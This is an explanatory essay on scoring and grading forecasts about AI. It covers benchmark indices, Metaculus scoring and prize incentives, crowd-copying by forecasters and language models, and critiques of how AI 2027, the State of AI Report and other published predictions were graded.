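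ForecastBench converts the average adjusted penalty into a Brier Index, which is 100% × (1 − √penalty). Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper, but they corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58% if she says 70% and an index of 70% if she says 100%. The incentive to exaggerate almost disappears with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. Because ForecastBench averages the penalties before converting them, the conversion doesn't change the ranking.

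ForecastBench's index can still mislead anyone comparing scores from different dates. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts stayed the same. When calculating the index, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back to the adjusted penalty. The superforecasters' adjusted penalty had not changed, but newer questions had raised the average difficulty.

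Prophet Arena's market comparison is easier to interpret because the model and the market forecast the same events at the same time. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. The betting return is a narrower measure, in which a simulated bettor stakes one dollar on each market, choosing "yes" if the model's probability is above the market price and "no" if it is below. At a price of 50 cents, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same bet and the same return, so the measure doesn't reward a model for stating the right level of confidence. GPT-5 had the best return of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, but its bets still lost about six cents per dollar.

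All these platforms ask their questions before anyone knows the answers. This largely prevents a problem that Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025): when researchers test models on past events, the answers can leak in through training data or search results. The paper also warns that success on a benchmark may not carry over to forecasting in general. Live questions don't solve that problem, since a model that does well on thousands of sports markets may do badly on AI timelines.

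### When the scoring rule picks the winner

Metaculus used to publish two combined forecasts. The Community Prediction was a median that gave recent forecasts more weight, and the Metaculus Prediction also took forecasters' track records into account. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023) compared them on questions about AI:

| | Yes/no questions: Brier score | Continuous questions: CRPS |
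|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

Lower is better in both columns. On continuous questions, the community forecast scored slightly better by the CRPS, which accounts for distance from the outcome, but the platform's own forecast scored better by the log score. The gap in CRPS was small and both forecasts clearly beat the baseline, so the reversal is a poor reason to prefer either. Still, a platform could have named a different winner by publishing a different proper score.

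Recent results comparing bots with professional forecasters use only the log score. In spring 2026 the bot team trailed the professionals by 2.51 points per question on yes/no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numeric questions. There were fewer than 30 numeric questions, and Metaculus advises against giving much weight to the breakdown by question type. A CRPS comparison on the same questions would show whether the bots' forecasts were also closer to the actual outcomes.

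### Picking questions

Choosing easy questions raises a forecaster's expected Baseline score, as it does under other proper rules. Someone who is rightly 99% sure of an answer expects about +92 points, while someone facing a coin toss expects 0. The Peer score removes this advantage because everyone else gets the same points for the obvious answer. It still gives forecasters a reason, though a weaker one, to look for questions on which others are careless or have stopped updating.

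Ranking people by their average score also favors those who have answered few questions. When Metaculus first tried ranking by average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. Metaculus then required at least 30 questions, and the top places went to people who had answered between 30 and 40. The final system has no minimum, but it gives anyone who has answered fewer than 40 questions a score of zero for each question they are short.

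This stops a short lucky run from winning, but a strong forecaster still has reason to avoid joining questions late. If she has averaged +20 over 40 questions and joins a new one halfway through, scoring +20 for the remaining time, her time-averaged score on it is +10. Her overall average falls to 19.8, even though she forecast as well as before and gave readers more information. Metaculus has suggested weighting each score by how long the forecast stood, which would keep her average at 20, or letting people exclude questions before they first forecast them. Both ideas would make the system more complicated, and the second would allow people to choose favourable questions openly.

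FutureEval ranks bots by total score rather than average score. In spring 2026, a bot from FutureSearch had an average high enough for the top five but came 41st because it had answered only 51 questions. Ranking by totals rewards bots for answering every question and reduces the effect of a lucky average. However, a very good forecaster with time for only a few questions will lose to a fairly good one that answers them all. ForecastBench limits the choice of questions more directly by requiring at least 95% of the forecasts and filling in any missing ones at 50%.

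### Copying the crowd

Forecasters can score very well on Metaculus by copying the crowd. The Community Prediction has an average Peer score of 14.8 because combining forecasts removes many individual errors. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, the Community Prediction would have come second in the bot contest for the last quarter of 2024.

Language models have also taken the shortcut of copying market prices. ForecastBench showed some models the market price of each question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. On Prophet Arena, a program that only repeated the market price would have had the second-best Brier score when ranked with the five highlighted models.

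Dominus calculated that, as of August 2026, submitting the market price shown with each market question on ForecastBench would have given an index of 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and the best AI system, from the company Cassi, scored 76.6. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own simple models had a median index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the index from copying the price.

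These figures show that a reader should compare a system's score with the score from copying the market, and not only with 50%. They don't establish how any particular system works, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market.

The simplest way to stop forecasters from copying the crowd's forecast is to hide it. Metaculus does this at the start of many questions, and it hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots throughout FutureEval. But readers then have to wait to see the crowd's forecast, and a bot with a search tool may still find a similar question on another market and copy the forecast there.

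A platform can instead subtract the crowd's score, so that a forecaster who copies the crowd exactly earns zero. Metaculus's older Relative score worked this way. Most people did worse than the crowd and got negative scores, which many found demoralizing and which discouraged people from joining tournaments. The Peer score compares each forecaster with the average individual, so more people get positive scores, but it rewards copying again. A platform could avoid this trade-off by showing forecasters their Peer scores and showing readers the comparison with the crowd.

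### Contests that reward exaggeration

A forecaster who wants first prize may have reason to exaggerate even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one prize goes to the best score. If they all report 60%, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one of them reports 100% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 60%.

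*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who care about beating their rivals in this kind of competition should report more extreme probabilities than they believe. A reader who adopts the winner's stated probabilities will therefore be overconfident, even though the contest used a proper score.

Metaculus weakens the incentive by dividing the prize money among forecasters. Each forecaster's share is proportional to the square of her total Peer score, or zero if the total is negative. Under this formula, the spring winner, with 5,442 points, would earn about 2.1 times as much as the tenth-placed bot, with 3,750, for 45% more points. Squaring gives forecasters a strong reason to answer every question and to start early.

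Setting prizes by the square of a forecaster's total score also rewards risk. The average squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance, so a forecaster can gain by making her total less predictable. In an invented contest with few questions, honest forecasts might give an average total of 100 points with a standard deviation of 50, while exaggerated ones give 95 with a standard deviation of 80. Counting negative totals as zero, the average square is about 12,500 for honest forecasts and 15,100 for exaggerated ones, so exaggerating earns more on average.

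With 25 times as many independent questions, both averages grow 25-fold but the standard deviations grow only fivefold. Honest forecasting then gives about 6.3 million and exaggerating gives about 5.8 million. Metaculus therefore calls its method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. The minimum payment adds a smaller incentive to gamble. Tournaments ending after 1 June 2025 pay nothing to anyone whose share is under $50, so a forecaster just below that amount has little to lose.

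The independence of the questions matters as much as their number. If 40 questions all depend on whether one company releases a new model, extreme forecasts on all 40 are effectively a single large bet. FutureEval limits this by giving some related questions less weight. In spring 2026, the same ten bots would have led without the weights, though the eighth and tenth would have swapped places. Weighting loses some information, and the organisers have to judge in advance which questions are related.

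Paying forecasters in direct proportion to their Peer scores would remove the reward for risk, but those with negative totals would owe money. If the organisers waived those debts, forecasters with totals near zero would again have a reason to gamble.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues found a way to award a single prize and keep honesty the best strategy, which they set out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). The organisers hold a lottery on each question. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning the lottery is

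(1 + her score − the average of the others' scores) ÷ n.

In the contest with ten forecasters who believe 60%, the score could be 1 minus the Brier penalty. A forecaster who says 60% like everyone else has a 10% chance of winning. If she says 100%, her chance is 11.6% when the event happens and 3.6% when it doesn't. Given her 60% belief, her chance averages 8.4%, so exaggerating makes her less likely to win. With many questions, the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries, and honest forecasting is still the best strategy if the questions are independent.

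The disadvantage is that luck matters much more. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score is 0.02 better than her nine rivals', roughly the gap between superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025. She would have a 10.2% chance of winning each lottery. Over 300 questions she would expect 30.6 wins, against just under 30 for each rival, but chance alone moves the count by about five either way. The organisers would need many thousands of questions before the prize reliably went to the best forecaster. Ranking the scores would identify her much sooner if everyone reported honestly.

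## How published forecasts about AI were graded

Forecasting platforms announce their scoring rules before anyone makes a forecast. Most published predictions about AI came with no such rule, so whoever graded them later had to decide how much credit to give predictions that were nearly right, came true late, or were true but obvious.

### AI 2027: grading by speed

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that working out specific hypotheses in detail is worthwhile even if each one is unlikely. Scoring by the share of predictions that came true would heavily penalize that detail. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, measured speed instead. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, so 1 means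 on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put reality at about 65% of the predicted speed, which doesn't mean that 65% of the predictions were right.

A speed can be turned into a new date. The scenario appeared in April 2025 (2025.25) and the writers' formula puts the automation of coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later, so

new date = 2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ speed.

At 65% of the forecast pace, the date moves to December 2027, and at 60% to early 2028. This method uses a forecast's details in a way that a hit rate doesn't, because a reader can keep the predicted events and stretch out their timing. Progress can't be measured against a forecast of "2027 to 2036" because it doesn't say where things should stand halfway. But the formula assumes that everything moves at the same speed and will continue to do so. The writers expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so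 they pushed their dates back further.

They should also have expected a speed below 100%, since their median dates were later than the story's. Even a story in which every step takes its most likely time tends to run late, because a step can't finish much early but can finish very late. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 20% chance of taking one month, a 50% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking six. The story allows two months for each step, or 20 in all, but the average total is 30. Reality would then run at about 67% of the story's speed even if every probability was right.

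### Averaging by category or by prediction

The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories, such as computing power, and then across them, which gave 58–66% depending on the details. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. For example, if those seven ran at 100% and the other eight, two in each of four categories, ran at 55%, the average over predictions would be 76% and the average over the five categories would be 64%.

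The AI Futures Project prefers the category figure because the group is mostly uncertain about what a given amount of computing power can achieve, and less about how much of it companies will buy. That is a good reason, and the choice made the group's own forecast look worse. If graders routinely averaged by prediction, a forecaster could also raise the result by splitting one safe prediction into seven.

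### One missed benchmark

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real faults in software. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. The grade depends on the method:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Wrong |
| Half credit for approaching the threshold | 0.5 |
| Error | 10.5 percentage points |
| Actual score ÷ predicted score | 88% |
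| Actual gain ÷ predicted gain | 2.5 ÷ 13, or 19% |
| The same, counting a score of 82% from late September | 10 ÷ 13, or 77% |

The 88% figure is the most flattering and the least useful, because a forecast of no change would have scored 103% by the same method and missed by only 2.5 points. The share of the predicted gain that occurred, 19%, better shows whether the story is on schedule, although one benchmark is weak evidence. If everything moved at that fraction of the predicted speed, coding automation would slip to 2034.

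The last row uses a result from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra computation to try several solutions in parallel. Some readers counted this result and judged the forecast only weeks late, while others objected that the extra computation made the comparison unfair. The scenario could have avoided this dispute by specifying how many attempts a model could make.

Another prediction existed in two versions, the forecasters' model and their published graph, which contained an error. It concerned a measure by METR, a research organisation, of how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail at it more than 20% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. The lower figure is the fairer grade for the published forecast, because readers could rely only on the graph, though the higher figure is more informative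 about the model.

A forecast's starting estimate can also be wrong. The writers had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was close to their original estimate for its start. One of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the speed for that category was so low more because of this correction than because of slow growth. In a reply to another reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) said the correction arguably made the grading too harsh. The error should still count in the grade, because it would have misled a reader who had planned around the original estimate, but "slow progress" is the wrong description of it.

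### Easy passages and vague ones

The graders found that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. One of these predictions was that companies would train a model to predict text and then to follow a written list of principles. The graders noted that this was already true when they published the scenario and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". It would score almost zero on a content measure, because it ruled out no future that anyone expected.

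Other passages were hard to grade because of their wording. The scenario described companies as "frequently" updating their models, and the graders agreed that releases had become more frequent. But a reader who had taken the word to mean daily or weekly retraining gave the prediction a B or B-minus. By contrast, the prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals was precise enough to be plainly wrong, since the graders estimated the actual lead at zero to two months.

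### Regrading with a different list

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and found that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It used 75% to estimate dates, which puts coding automation in about August 2027. The group had dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. The change from 65% to 75% is therefore not a measured acceleration. Dropping old items makes sense for tracking current speed, but a track record should include them.

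The largest error in the new list was about how prominent AI was in public opinion. The survey the group had chosen showed no progress, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but replacing it now would mean choosing the test after seeing the result. They also called the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects.

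Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from a METR report that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Grading the scenario by a single overall speed had hidden progress on the part that mattered most to its writers. The 4% forecast is also easier to grade than the scenario because it can be given a logarithmic score, which is −3.2 or worse.

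Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and rated the *AI 2027* scenario among the most accurate. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

### Hits, partials and misses

The annual State of AI Report (2026) closes with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and its authors grade them publicly a year later. Of 69 graded so far, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the right event at the wrong size. The overall figure depends on what a partial is worth:

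| Credit for a partial | All 69 forecasts | Made in 2021 (4 hits, 0 partials, 4 misses) | Made in 2025 (2 hits, 5 partials, 3 misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 57% | 50% | 45% |
| Full | 67% | 50% | 70% |

With no credit for partials, 2025 was the worst year on record. With full credit, it was slightly better than average.

Half credit allows for detailed forecasts that are useful despite one wrong detail, but it can also reward padding. Suppose a prediction has a 10% chance of coming true. The forecaster adds an unrelated condition with a 90% chance, and the grader gives one point if both hold and half a point if exactly one does. Both hold 9% of the time and exactly one holds 82% of the time, so the expected credit rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Requiring the forecast to be "directionally right" makes padding harder, but the grader must still decide which condition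 sets the direction.

State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* gave a recent partial grade to the prediction that opposition to data centres would take the United States by storm and sway some of the 2026 elections. According to the report, opposition did become a campaign issue, but the grade was published before the November results, so the election half of the prediction was still unresolved. Waiting a month would have allowed a firmer grade.

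The predictions also vary greatly in difficulty, yet each correct one counts as one hit. One correct prediction was that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, which is close to predicting no change. Another was that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, which happened within three months. Some grades were also arguably generous. The forecasters had predicted more than $100 million of investment in organisations dedicated to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. They counted Anthropic's $450 million fundraising as a hit, although Anthropic also builds and sells AI models.

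The State of AI Report argues that a coin toss is the wrong comparison for its record because most of its predictions concern unusual events, and it favors calls that are "wrong in an informative way". The argument is sound, but readers can't check how far it applies. If informed observers would have given these events a 20% chance on average, about 14 of the 69 should have come true, and 33 hits is an outstanding record. If they would have given 50%, 34 or 35 should have come true, and the record shows no special insight. A probability or market price published beside each prediction would have let readers judge how difficult the predictions were.

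They also give no credit for predictions that come true late. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of export controls. Grading by speed would have credited the prediction as right, but noted that events moved more slowly than predicted. A one-year deadline is better for readers who had to act within the year, while grading by speed is better for those who want to know where things are heading.

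### Verdicts before the deadline

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicted that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow. Two years later, one reader sorted eight of its claims into four groups:

| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outpaces college graduates; computing power and algorithms keep improving at the predicted rate; investment grows enormously |
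| Wrong | Open models fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead |
| Open | AI does an AI researcher's job by 2027; the US government starts a formal project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early | An intelligence explosion in 2027–29; superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

The essay scores 75% if only the four decided claims count, or 38% if all eight do. Neither figure is a good summary, because the four undecided claims include the ones that made the essay famous, and the three successes are mostly continuations of trends, which tend to be easier to predict and quicker to check. "On track" is also weaker than "true", because a trend can still break before its deadline.

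The one "wrong" verdict rests on an interpretation of the essay's claim that open models would fade. Open models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones, so they had not faded. But a defender could say the essay meant only that the very best models would stay closed, which they did. The grader chose the broader meaning because the essay's policy advice depended on it, so a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it that way. Judging a forecast by what a careful reader would have understood is sensible, since otherwise a writer could be vague at first and choose the safest meaning later. The grader also said that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict.

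### Surveys that ask for numbers

Surveys avoid most disputes over interpretation by asking everyone the same numerical questions. For AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later published the outcomes. The last column below applies the "share of predicted gain" method to the median forecasts:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ predicted change |
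|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

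These forecasts were all equally precise, so nobody gained by being vague. As the table shows, they were close on two benchmarks, far too low on revenue and far too high on public concern. Most respondents were fairly junior in AI and expected rapid progress, so the results don't represent experts in general.

The survey still left some choices to the graders. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's reported scores were 71.7% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath. People who had answered earlier therefore faced a harder task. If the starting score is 71.7% instead of 55%, the actual gain on SWE-bench was only 56% of the predicted gain. AI Digest rejected that starting score because o3 had been allowed five attempts. A correction to the OSWorld outcome, from 66.3% to 72.6%, raised the median forecaster's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

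One decision about whether to count a question as resolved mattered even more. The survey asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its published risk ratings in four areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI raised the first two ratings, then switched to a new rating system that dropped persuasion. In 2025 AI Digest expected to leave the question about chemical and biological threats unresolved, because the new system tracked them differently, but the final results count it as a "yes". Using the median answers, the average Brier penalty is a respectable 0.14 without that question but 0.26 with it, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

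### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on particular risks, answered 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that came about:

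| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each group's figure is treated as a single forecast, the experts' average logarithmic score is −1.55, clearly better than the other group's −2.60. The comparison between groups means more than either average alone, because anyone will give a low probability to an outcome that is defined narrowly enough.

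Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the institute reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Whether the experts appear more accurate therefore depends on which questions a writer quotes. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

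Individuals also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a formula that uses no knowledge of AI can score well while missing the surprises that readers most need to hear about. The institute also found no consistent link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term dangers, so the results don't help much in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

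### A vote share mistaken for a probability

The institute now also surveys a panel of more than 300 experts. One question describes a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer treatments. The institute asks the experts which scenario will fit best, so one wrong detail doesn't rule a scenario out.

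The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress. Critics objected that a scenario can be the best fit of three without coming true. The more serious objection was that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, and a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, and so should one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. But the first expert is certain that "rapid" will lose the vote, while the second thinks it has a 23% chance of winning.

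The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. In 2030 it can grade the predicted vote shares, but not probabilities, because it never asked for them. The panel's members will also be judging a question they made forecasts about, so some may see the world as closer to the scenario they predicted.

### Self-grading, hindsight and missing probabilities

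Writers who grade their own forecasts know what they meant, which helps when the wording is unclear but also makes leniency hard to detect. *AI 2027* predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind America's. The group called this "basically right" in an earlier version of its August regrading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which estimated the gap at four months and argued that the true gap was probably larger. The later version gives the same verdict but estimates the gap at seven months. Both judgements are reasonable, but the scenario set no margin of error, so a reader can't tell what gap would have counted as wrong.

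Hindsight can also change what a prediction seems to have meant. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made an easier and a harder forecast in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In one area, the easier task was organising a child's birthday party and the harder one was organising a wedding for 100 guests. This format is excellent for judging precision, because the harder claim has a lower probability and neither can be mistaken for the other.

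Grading was still difficult. One of the 20% forecasts was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal or conference. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that it could explain the work well enough to publish. The author called the verdict ambiguous but felt that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", having thought mainly about the mathematics when making it. The Brier penalty for that forecast is 0.64 if the event counts and 0.04 if it doesn't. That one judgement changes the average penalty over ten forecasts by 0.06, compared with an expected average of 0.16 for an honest forecaster with these probabilities. The author also used AI models to help with the grading, and they gave different verdicts on the birthday party forecast.

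Even clear results are weak evidence when there are few of them. Todd also checked five of his own forecasts from 2025 and found that three were within his stated ranges, though some deadlines had not yet passed. If these were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. The questions weren't independent, though, because faster AI progress would push most of the answers in the same direction. For the same reason, a forecaster who expected fast progress and was right over 18 months has something closer to one success than to dozens.

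Forecasts with no probability give a grader the least information. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but so loosely that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term before assessing the claim. It gave the company some credit for predicting anything at all, said that more precision and earlier milestones would have been better, and put the chance of the prediction being right at about 6%. That 6% forecast will receive a Brier penalty of 0.004 if the prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true. Anthropic's own forecast can be marked right or wrong under Redwood's definition, but it can't be given a Brier penalty because it has no probability.
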